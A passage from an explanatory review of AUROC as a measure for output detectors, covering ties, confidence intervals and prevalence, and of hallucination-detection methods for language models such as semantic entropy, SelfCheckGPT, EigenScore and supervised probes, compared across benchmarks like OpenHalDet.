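If an abnormal and a normal case have the same score, the pair counts as half. Suppose the abnormal prompt at 0.3 had scored 0.4, level with a normal one. It would then have two wins and a tie, and the AUROC would be 15.5/20 = 0.775. On the plot, the threshold passes both prompts at once, so the curve rises diagonally, and the triangle under the diagonal adds the area of half a pair. Without this rule, a detector that gave every prompt the same score would get 0 if ties counted as losses and 1 if they counted as wins, even though it can't tell the prompts apart.

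Coarse scales produce many ties. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". About a tenth of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan were tied. The AUC was 0.893, compared with 0.911 under a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings, so the coarse scale probably lowered the AUC slightly. The same can happen with a detector that asks a model a question three times and scores it by how many answers agree.

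If a detector outputs only a yes-or-no verdict, its ROC curve has a single point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the straight lines connecting that point to the corners is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. A detector that catches 80% of abnormal cases and flags 10% of normal ones therefore gets 0.85. This is also its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on abnormal cases and its accuracy on normal ones.

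### Reading the number

An AUROC of 1 means that every abnormal case scores above every normal one, so some threshold separates the two without error on the test set. Random scores give 0.5 on average. An AUROC of 0.75 means that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores above a randomly chosen normal one 75% of the time. This is different from classifying 75% of inputs correctly, since a deployed detector isn't given pairs known to contain one case of each kind.

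An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank normal cases above abnormal ones. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) compares hallucination detectors that need little computing power, including one based on BERTScore, which uses a neural network to measure how similar two texts are. On summaries, this detector's AUROC was 0.468, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.442 to 0.493. Reversing a detector's scores changes its AUROC to one minus the original value, so this one would reach 0.532, which is still almost useless.

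Researchers need to decide whether high or low scores indicate an abnormal case before they look at the test labels. If they pick whichever direction works better on the test set, even random scores will get an AUC of at least 0.5, and on a test set of 10 abnormal and 190 normal cases their AUC would average about 0.57.

A detector's scores can be informative even when its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose half the attacks on a model are gibberish with very high perplexity, the other half are stock phrases with very low perplexity, and ordinary prompts fall in between. Half of the attack-prompt pairs then have the attack scoring higher and half have it scoring lower, so the AUROC is 0.5. But two thresholds, one high and one low, would separate every attack from the ordinary prompts.

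AUROC is undefined when a test set contains only one class, because there are no pairs of positive and negative examples to compare. *HalluScan* (2026), another hallucination benchmark, had to leave out three of its 12 combinations of model and subject for this reason.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order doesn't affect it. Multiplying the nine scores by 100, or squaring them, leaves the same 15 pairs correctly ordered. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so the two give the same AUROC. The *total* negative log probability may give a different one, because it isn't divided by the number of tokens.

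AUROC is appealing in large part because researchers can use it to compare detectors without putting their scores on a common scale or choosing a threshold for each. For example, one detector's scores may run from 50 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1.

ROC AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, because the TPR and the FPR each use only one class. If every normal prompt in the example appeared ten times, there would be 150 wins in 200 pairs, and the AUC would still be 0.75. But precision at a threshold of 0.55 would fall from 3 correct alarms out of 4 to 3 out of 13.

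Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make AUROC their main measure in *PARALLAX* because accuracy or precision would be hard to compare across their test sets. They compare 22 hallucination detectors on six collections of answers, some with as many false answers as correct ones and others split roughly 30 to 70.

ROC AUC does not change with prevalence as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Copying cases to change the prevalence keeps these distributions the same, but a real-world change in prevalence may not. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that it is unreasonable to expect stable distributions if a class contains subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates, or if the features a classifier uses are causes of the class.

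Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the criticism overstated. They distinguish problems in which the class causes the features from those in which the features cause the class. An infection causes fever and coughing, so an epidemic produces more patients with much the same symptoms as before, and the ROC curve should stay the same. Webb and Ting's example, in which the features cause the class, was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the golfer's schedule is free. If the golfer starts playing more often, the weather or the schedule must have changed, and so have the classifier's inputs.

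Detectors for language models plausibly include both kinds. An attacker decides to attack and then writes the prompt, so doubling the number of attackers with the same tools would leave the curve roughly unchanged. False answers look more like the golf example. If users ask harder questions, the share of false answers rises, but the model will also be unsure of more of its correct answers, so the scores of the correct answers will shift.

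Fawcett and Flach concede the point about subgroups, and hallucination detection has a clear case of it. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked language models each question three times and used the disagreement between the answers as the score. They split the model's errors into those where it mostly repeated one wrong answer and those where its wrong answers varied. For a model called LLaDA, on a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.506 for repeated errors and 0.963 for varying ones, each measured against correct answers. (Part of this gap is built in, as they point out, because they sorted the errors by agreement and then scored them by disagreement.)

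AUROC is an average over pairs, so the overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of error is. Repeated errors made up 77.4% of LLaDA's total, which gives

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61

For another model, Dream, only 30.3% of errors were repeated errors. If LLaDA had had the same share, the same detector would have scored an AUROC of 0.82 on it, without getting better or worse at detecting either kind of error.

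### The normal model

It helps to have a picture of what a given AUROC looks like. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), both curves have the same width, and the abnormal one sits d standard deviations higher. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The derivation is short. Draw one score from each class and subtract the normal score from the abnormal one. The difference has an average of d standard deviations. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, so its own standard deviation is √2 times as large as that of either class. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d/√2).

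| Gap d | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% |

An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations, so the two curves still overlap heavily. The last column of the table shows how this limits the detector: at 0.76, it misses six abnormal cases in ten even when the operator accepts false alarms on a tenth of normal traffic. (At stricter limits the picture gets worse.)

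Real scores rarely form two bell curves of equal width. Perplexities, for example, tend to have a long tail of high values. But the formula still works if a single order-preserving transformation, perhaps taking logarithms, would give both distributions that shape, because such a transformation doesn't change the AUROC.

The assumption of equal widths is harder to satisfy. If the widths differ, a term that combines the two variances replaces the √2. The ROC curves of two detectors with the same AUROC can also cross, so that one catches more abnormal cases at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones. Held and Rueeger, biostatisticians at the University of Zurich, use the equal-width model to get a confidence interval for AUROC from one for d, so their AUROC interval also depends on that assumption.

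### How far to trust a figure from a small test set

An AUROC computed from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of cases would give a slightly different one. Hanley and McNeil's formula for its standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Here A is the AUROC, and m and n are the numbers of abnormal and normal cases. Q₁ is the chance that two random abnormal cases both outscore a random normal one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random abnormal case outscores two random normal ones. Both can be estimated from the scores. Hanley and McNeil suggest approximating them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) when planning a study, before there are any scores.

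An AUROC of 0.80 measured on 10 abnormal and 190 normal cases has a standard error of 0.085. A rough 95% interval is two standard errors either way, so the true value could be from about 0.63 to 0.97. With 500 cases of each kind, the standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.83.

The first test set has 1,900 pairs, but they all involve the same ten abnormal cases, so one unluckily chosen case affects 190 pairs at once. This makes the standard error larger than the 0.009 it would be if the pairs were independent. The standard error usually depends mainly on the size of the smaller class.

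With the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂, the standard error depends on which class is smaller. At an AUROC of 0.80, it is 0.055 with 190 abnormal and 10 normal cases, but 0.085 with the numbers swapped. Hanley and McNeil assumed exponential distributions, in which the class with higher scores is also more spread out, so a small sample of it adds more noise. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, object that real scores often violate this assumption. They also quote an upper limit for the variance that doesn't depend on it, A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class. For ten cases and an AUROC of 0.80, this allows a standard error of up to 0.126. The limit is safe, but they say such limits are often too loose to be useful.

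Most recent papers use a bootstrap instead. Researchers draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the AUROC on the new set, repeat both steps a thousand times or more, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In a stratified bootstrap, they resample each class separately, which keeps the numbers of abnormal and normal cases fixed.

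*OpenHalDet* reports such intervals for answers by Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. A detector that compares repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.827 on TriviaQA, with an interval from 0.810 to 0.845. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.595, with an interval from 0.510 to 0.681. The second interval is about five times as wide and nearly reaches 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

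Neither interval accounts for every source of variation. The bootstrap in *OpenHalDet* resamples finished cases without generating new answers, labelling them again or refitting the detector. It also works badly at extreme AUC values. If every abnormal case scores higher than every normal one, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, even with only five cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives an interval of zero width when the AUC is exactly 1, and they warn that symmetric intervals are misleading when it is close to 1.

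Comparing two detectors takes more data than estimating the AUROC of one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 abnormal and 176 normal cases for each detector. Their figure assumes separate test sets. If both detectors score the same cases, as they usually do in this field, much of the sampling error is shared and cancels out in the difference between their AUROCs. A paired bootstrap uses this by repeatedly resampling the cases, computing both AUROCs on each resample and recording the difference.

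*The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a detector that uses the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. It compares this detector with a method that takes more compute, which checks whether several answers agree in meaning. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, the first-token detector was reliably ahead for Mistral and Qwen, but for Llama its lead disappeared in about 8% of resamples. The paper therefore describes the first-token detector as matching the agreement method, not beating it, which seems right.

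Many published detector rankings rest on small differences in AUROC. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares detectors for closed models and finds that, when several score close together, switching between two ways of aggregating AUROC changes which one leads. Some of these reversals involved differences of about 0.001. The paper therefore does not name a winner on any single benchmark.

### The on-device audit

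One audit of hallucination detectors shows how much results can depend on a few cases. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested whether the usual methods work on models small enough for a phone or laptop. They asked Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 200 questions each from TriviaQA, using versions with about three billion weights, stored at reduced precision to save memory. They ran four detectors on the answers. One used the token probabilities of the answer. The other three compared the answer with five more sampled from the same model, or compared those samples with one another.

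Llama answered only 12 trivia questions correctly and Qwen only five. False answers are the positives here, so the abnormal class was much larger than the normal class.

| Detector | Llama 3.2, 12 correct answers | Qwen2.5, 5 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with sampled answers | 0.836 [0.746, 0.908] | 0.873 [0.767, 0.965] |
| Contradictions with sampled answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.723 [0.543, 0.883] | 0.856 [0.720, 0.960] |
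| Token probabilities | 0.718 [0.573, 0.838] | 0.887 [0.815, 0.946] |
| Spread of meanings among sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 0.691 [0.499, 0.859] | 0.892 [0.798, 0.964] |

Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama and first on Qwen, while word overlap fell from first on Llama to third on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.80 (on a scale from −1 to 1), and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" from one model to the other.

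Seventeen correct answers are weak evidence for that conclusion. On Qwen, the best and worst detectors differ by 0.036, or 35 of the 975 pairs. One correct answer moving past 35 of the 195 false ones in the ranking would close the gap. With four detectors, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

Mittal and Mittal acknowledge that the intervals overlap, that the small class limits what the data can show, and that two models can provide at most a counterexample. Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare detectors that scored the same answers, and a paired bootstrap might have shown a difference between word overlap and semantic entropy on Llama. Still, the results are compatible with the four detectors performing about equally well on each model. Their advice to test a detector on the model it will monitor is reasonable even if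 the ranking doesn't invert between models, because nobody has shown that the ranking is stable.

At Qwen's accuracy, collecting 500 correct answers would take about 20,000 questions. Using easier questions would reduce that number, but it might also change which errors the model makes.

The audit also ran the four detectors on TruthfulQA, where the AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the automatic labeling, which marked about 60% of the answers correct, although published figures for models of this size are below 30%. They may well be right, but a model can also repeat a common misconception every time it is asked, and that would defeat detectors that rely on disagreement between answers. The classes were much closer to balanced here and most of the intervals were narrower, but neither makes the AUROCs reliable if the labels are wrong.

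### Threshold, calibration and the cost of errors

Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can't be used to choose one or to check whether an existing one still works. Suppose an update to the language model adds 0.5 to each of the nine scores. The AUROC is still 0.75, but at the old threshold of 0.55 the detector now flags all nine prompts.

ROC AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a detector gives a group of answers an 80% probability of being false, about 80% of them should be. Halving every probability would ruin calibration without changing the order of any pair. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, therefore measure calibration separately from ROC AUC. They test "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each.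 They measure calibration by sorting the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy, so an operator who relied on the stated probabilities would trust too many wrong verdicts.

They also compute a second AUROC, which measures whether a judge's confidence is higher for its correct verdicts than for its mistakes, regardless of whether the verdict was "hallucination" or "no hallucination". The decision models did only moderately well on this measure. The two measures are easy to confuse because papers may call either one "AUROC".

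Finally, AUROC counts every misranked pair equally. In the nine-score example, swapping the normal prompt at 0.8 with the abnormal one at 0.7 raises it to 0.80, and so does swapping the normal prompt at 0.4 with the abnormal one at 0.3. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping any two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would care about the first swap but hardly at all about the second, so some papers add measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

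Two detectors with the same area can make very different errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested judges on spotting answers that a source document contradicted or didn't support. A small decision model from Perplexity caught 68.5% of these answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones. OpenAI's much more expensive gpt-6-sol caught 94.1% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Both have an area of 0.83 when scored on their verdicts alone. Someone who wants to block bad answers automatically would probably prefer the Perplexity model, and someone with staff to check every flagged answer might prefer gpt-6-sol.

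## Detecting hallucinations

Detectors of false answers differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, some check whether several answers to the same question agree, some use the model's hidden states, and some compare the answer with an outside source. Researchers introduced most of these ideas between 2021 and 2024 and tested them on different models, questions and labels, so the original results are hard to compare.

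*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark from June 2026, tests 16 hallucination detectors. Four open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) answered questions from 17 datasets, which cover tasks such as trivia, reading comprehension, summarization, mathematics, code and tool use. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The researchers dropped the abstentions, and every detector scored the same remaining answers.

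The researchers trained the detectors that need training on 60% of each dataset and tested them on questions from the same dataset, which is an easier test than questions from an unfamiliar dataset. They also used the test set to choose whether high or low values of each score indicate hallucination, so none of the AUROCs is below 0.5.

### Token confidence

The simplest score is the perplexity of the answer. False answers should have a higher perplexity if the model gives high probability to facts it has learned and spreads its probability more widely when it is guessing. Perplexity is also very fast to compute. In *OpenHalDet*, scoring 100 answers took 4.5 seconds.

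However, a model can also spread its probability over several phrasings of a fact it has learned. For example, it might split its probability between "1871", "In 1871" and "The station opened in 1871", which makes each one look improbable.

Length-normalised entropy, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2021, takes into account answers that the model could have given but didn't. The detector samples several answers, computes the average negative log probability per token for each, and averages the results. If three answers have averages of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.3, the score is 0.8. The score still doesn't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three models from 2023, with ten sampled answers per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 to 0.66, compared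 with 0.75 to 0.77 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning.

The gap was much smaller when Hajji and colleagues pooled all their datasets and tested six newer models. Length-normalised entropy reached 0.72 to 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75 to 0.80, and plain perplexity 0.68 to 0.78. The questions and labels also differed between the two studies, so the newer models may not explain the smaller gap.

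*OpenHalDet* adds less evidence on this point than it seems to. Its printed formula for length-normalised entropy omits the division by length. On Qwen3 8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets. The code uses the single answer's token probabilities when the samples' token probabilities are missing, which presumably happened here.

Another method, self-evaluation, shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of a "no" as the score. This takes one extra call per answer. Self-evaluation was the best training-free method on both Qwen3 models in *OpenHalDet*, with average AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71. It was also the best of six methods in *HalluScan*, with an AUROC of 0.69 on models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 worked less well, averaging 0.58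 to 0.64 in *OpenHalDet*.

### Agreement among sampled answers

When a model is asked the same question several times, its answers tend to agree if it has learned the answer and differ if it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this to score an answer, checking each sentence against several other sampled answers to the same question. It needs only the model's text output, so it also works on closed models.

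One version of SelfCheckGPT uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each sentence in the answer, the *OpenHalDet* implementation averages the probability of a contradiction over the samples, then uses the highest average as the answer's score. If an answer has three sentences with averages of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, it scores 0.7. Averaging over the sentences would give only 0.3, even though one false sentence makes the answer false.

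Semantic entropy measures disagreement among the samples themselves. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start from the fact that people can express one idea in many ways, so they compute uncertainty over meanings instead of words. Suppose a user asks when a small town's railway station opened, and the detector samples ten answers. Six give 1871, three give 1874 and one gives 1869, all in varying words. An NLI model puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, which produces clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

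H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. This discrete version counts answers, while the other version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

The clustering step can separate answers that agree. "It opened in March 1871" entails "It opened in 1871", but the reverse isn't true, so a strict NLI model would put them in separate clusters. If one of the six answers added the month, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.17, even though the model's uncertainty about the year had not increased.

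Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than the answer the user received, so someone who was told 1869 would get the same warning as someone who was told 1871. SelfCheckGPT would give 1869 the higher score, because most of the samples contradict it.

Semantic entropy did poorly in *OpenHalDet*, with average AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62. This may be partly because the implementation weights answers by their total probability without correcting for length, so small differences per token add up over a long answer. If two long answers disagree and have total log probabilities of −40 and −45, the more probable one gets 99.3% of the weight and the entropy is 0.04, almost as low as if they agreed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52 on the two Llama models, while the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.83 on both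 with the same samples. But semantic entropy also trailed on short trivia answers, so the weighting is probably not the whole explanation.

*HalluScan* found a stranger failure on its small models, where semantic entropy tended to be *higher* for correct answers than for false ones.

Sampling is slow. In *OpenHalDet*, each of these methods took about 440 seconds per 100 answers with five extra answers per question, roughly a hundred times as long as perplexity. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the computation needed for semantic entropy.

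Better formulas may not improve detection much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note that semantic entropy and several similar methods all start from the same table of how strongly each sampled answer entails each of the others. The simplest method subtracts the table's average from one. In the railway example, with 1 for pairs in the same cluster and 0 for the rest, the average is (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.46 and the score is 0.54. Xue and colleagues then trained a neural network on labelled examples to learn the best way to detect hallucinations from the table. In each setting, the best existing method came close to the network's AUROC. The network only approximates the best possible detector that uses this table, but the result suggests that further gains will have to come from other evidence.

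### Why repeated errors escape

Suppose the station opened in 1871 but the model answers 1874 all ten times. The answers form one cluster and the entropy is 0, the same as if they had all been right. More samples would only confirm that the model keeps answering 1874. Entropy measures only how much the answers vary, so a detector can't use it to tell whether a consistent answer is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect answers and describe as a subset of hallucinations. Darshan and colleagues found that the size of this subset varies a lot between models.

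A misleading source can make a model repeat an error. Hajji and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B passages that contradicted themselves, so the questions about them had no valid answer. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 and perplexity had 0.50. But semantic entropy was the best of all their methods on questions that tested the model's own knowledge.

RAUQ, a method based on attention, did better on the contradictory passages. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. RAUQ computes a running confidence by mixing each token's probability with the previous token's confidence, scaled by an attention weight. The original version had an AUROC of 0.71, and a variant that uses attention to the passage and question reached 0.72. Hajji and colleagues chose the mixing proportion that gave the best AUROC on these same benchmarks.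 This gave RAUQ an advantage, but probably not enough to explain a gap of more than 0.2.

Long answers have a related problem, because a model builds on what it has already written. If it invents a university in a biography, it may then invent a degree to match. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined runs of false claims in answers from four Qwen3 models, and compared the first claim in each run with the ones that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 compared with 2,858).

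Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model's uncertainty peaks when it commits to a false claim and then falls, because the next words follow naturally from the claim. In these models, uncertainty about the next token halved within one token. A detector that measures only uncertainty is therefore more likely to catch the start of an invented story than the rest. Catching the start may be enough for an operator who wants to flag whole answers.

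### The geometry of hidden states

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for disagreement in the hidden states of the sampled answers, so it doesn't need an NLI model to decide which ones agree. Each answer supplies one vector, such as the hidden state of its last token or the average over all its tokens. The detector computes the covariance matrix of these vectors, whose eigenvalues λ₁, … λₖ measure how far they spread in different directions. With k answers,

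EigenScore = (1/k) × Σ log₁₀(λᵢ + 0.001)

The small constant keeps the logarithm finite when an eigenvalue is zero.

An idealised example uses five vectors of length 1 and omits the centring that a covariance normally involves. If all five point the same way, one eigenvalue is 5, the others are 0, and the score is −2.26. If three point one way and the other two share a direction at right angles to it, the eigenvalues are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is −1.64. If all five are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is about 0.

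Wang and colleagues propose a similar measure, the effective rank, which is easier to interpret. They rescale the singular values of the matrix of vectors to add up to one, compute their entropy, and take the exponential of the entropy. The result is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 5 when five vectors of equal length are at right angles, so it is a rough count of distinct meanings. The effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of their 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead over the next best method was only 0.002 to 0.003 on each model. EigenScore and semantic entropy were almost as good, which is not surprising because all three methods use the same ten answers.

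These methods need both repeated sampling and access to hidden states. They also miss errors that the model repeats. On the contradictory passages, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.47, the same as semantic entropy. In *OpenHalDet*, EigenScore averaged 0.61 to 0.65, below perplexity on all four models, and took about a hundred times as long.

### Probes trained on labelled answers

A probe can learn from examples which hidden states go with false answers. Azaria and Mitchell introduced one such probe, SAPLMA, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), using true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The *OpenHalDet* version averages the final layer's hidden states over the answer. A small neural network then uses this average to estimate the probability that the answer is a hallucination. Once trained, the probe doesn't need the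 language model to generate extra answers, and it took 4.6 seconds per 100 answers.

SAPLMA averaged 0.73 to 0.78 across the four models, well above perplexity and every agreement method. It may also catch some errors that the model repeats. On TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions, its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86, while the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT stayed around 0.67. A probe can in principle catch repeated errors because its labels mark false answers whether or not the model was sure of them. But it may only have learned which kinds of question in this collection the model tends to get wrong.

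SAPLMA needs labelled data for training. *OpenHalDet* measured running times on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 60 for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC in these runs was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 for perplexity. The exact figures are unreliable with so few test examples, but a detector that learns from labels should be the most affected by a shortage of data.

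*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes a way to train a detector without truth labels. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), the researcher computes semantic entropy for the training questions, splits the values into "high" and "low", and trains a logistic regression to predict the category from the hidden states of a single pass. After training, the probe estimates entropy without sampling. But because it still predicts entropy, it should also miss repeated errors, which count as "low" just like correct answers.

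*OpenHalDet* doesn't really test this idea. It lists the probe as learning from semantic entropy, but its implementation notes describe training on the labels "correct" and "hallucination". Its averages for the probe, from 0.62 on Qwen3 8B to 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B, are therefore results for another supervised probe.

### Learning from full next-token distributions

A trained detector can also work without hidden states. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) built LOS-Net, which learns from the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each step, not just those it did write. If the chosen token had a probability of 0.5, the other 0.5 might belong to a single token or be spread over fifty. Perplexity is the same in both cases, although the model's uncertainty is quite different.

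At each step, LOS-Net sorts the model's next-token probabilities and keeps the highest 1,000. It adds the probability and rank of the chosen token, then passes the sequence to a small network with about a million weights. Sorting discards which token each probability belongs to, but lets the same detector run on models with different vocabularies.

The 2025 preprint *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* compares LOS-Net with simple confidence scores and with versions trained only on the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks. The table gives the AUROC of the best method in each group.

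| Model and dataset | Simple scores | Trained on chosen tokens | LOS-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, Movies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, Movies | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The largest gains were on IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is favourable. Most of that gain came from training on labels, since the network that saw only the chosen tokens did nearly as well. The full distributions mattered more on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

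LOS-Net takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer, while Mistral took nearly two seconds to write one. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LOS-Net to a new model or dataset without further training, it did better than chance but didn't beat the simple scores. After less than a minute of training on labelled examples from the new setting, it beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases for new models and 15 of 18 for new datasets. An operator therefore needs some labelled examples for each new model or dataset. The operator also needs the token probabilities, and commercial interfaces that provide them typically do so for only a few of the most likely tokens.

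### Checking against a source or a second model

If an answer is supposed to be based on a document, a detector can compare the two directly. This works however high the model's confidence in the answer was. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained DeBERTa, a compact language model often used for natural language inference (NLI), on 21,000 examples from the HaluEval benchmark. The detector takes a question, a source and an answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is unfaithful to the source. Its AUROC on new examples from HaluEval was 0.977.

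On biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts, the same detector flagged nearly every claim and had an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing. The test set had only 106 cases, but the drop from 0.977 is far too large to be noise. A model pretrained on medical papers and then trained as a detector on only 484 labelled examples reached 0.81.

The high score on HaluEval may also partly reflect cues in the text being judged, rather than checking against the source. Chundru and Biswas removed the source from the test inputs to see whether the detector was using it. For summaries, the F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.73, so the source mattered there. For question answering, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector could evidently recognise the false answers without the source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that these answers contain implausible names and numbers. ChatGPT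 wrote them on request, and real errors may be harder to spot.

When there is no source to check an answer against, it can be compared with a second model's answers. Xue and colleagues sample answers from both models and measure how strongly the answers entail one another. If the first model repeatedly answers 1874 and the second consistently answers 1871, the disagreement reveals the first model's error. This doesn't work if both models have learned the same mistake. Adding a second model raised the estimated ceiling on AUROC, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

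To save money, they propose consulting the second model only when the first model's answers show moderate agreement. The detector accepts answers that agree closely and flags those that disagree strongly. In their tests, this kept performance high at a much lower cost. But when the first model repeats an error, its answers agree closely, so the detector accepts them without consulting the second model, even though catching repeated errors is much of the reason for having one.

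### Which methods lead in OpenHalDet

The table shows average AUROCs over the 17 datasets. The last column gives the time needed to score 100 answers on Llama 3.2 3B, including any extra sampling. The table also includes two more probes, MIND and PRISM. MIND uses the last token's hidden state as well as the average, and PRISM uses a prompt to bring out information about truth in the hidden states.

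| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 174 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 444 |
| EigenScore | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 434 |
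| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| MIND | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 84 |
| PRISM | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.8 |

*OpenHalDet* concludes that more access to a model doesn't guarantee better detection. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use only text averaged 0.661, those that also use probabilities 0.665, and those that use internal states 0.659. Scores varied widely among the methods that use internal states. SAPLMA and MIND, which learn from labelled answers, averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 on every model, while EigenScore, CCS and HaloScope, which make little or no use of labels, averaged between 0.57 and 0.65. Labels therefore seem to matter more than access, but they aren't sufficient, since ICR Probe, which is also supervised, reached only 0.59 to 0.61.

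Supervised probes scored highest on question answering, scientific reasoning and tool use on all four models. One of these probes, SAPLMA, scored 0.93 on tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.83 for perplexity. Supervised probes also led on all seven datasets the researchers tried with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, though by less than 0.01 on two of them.

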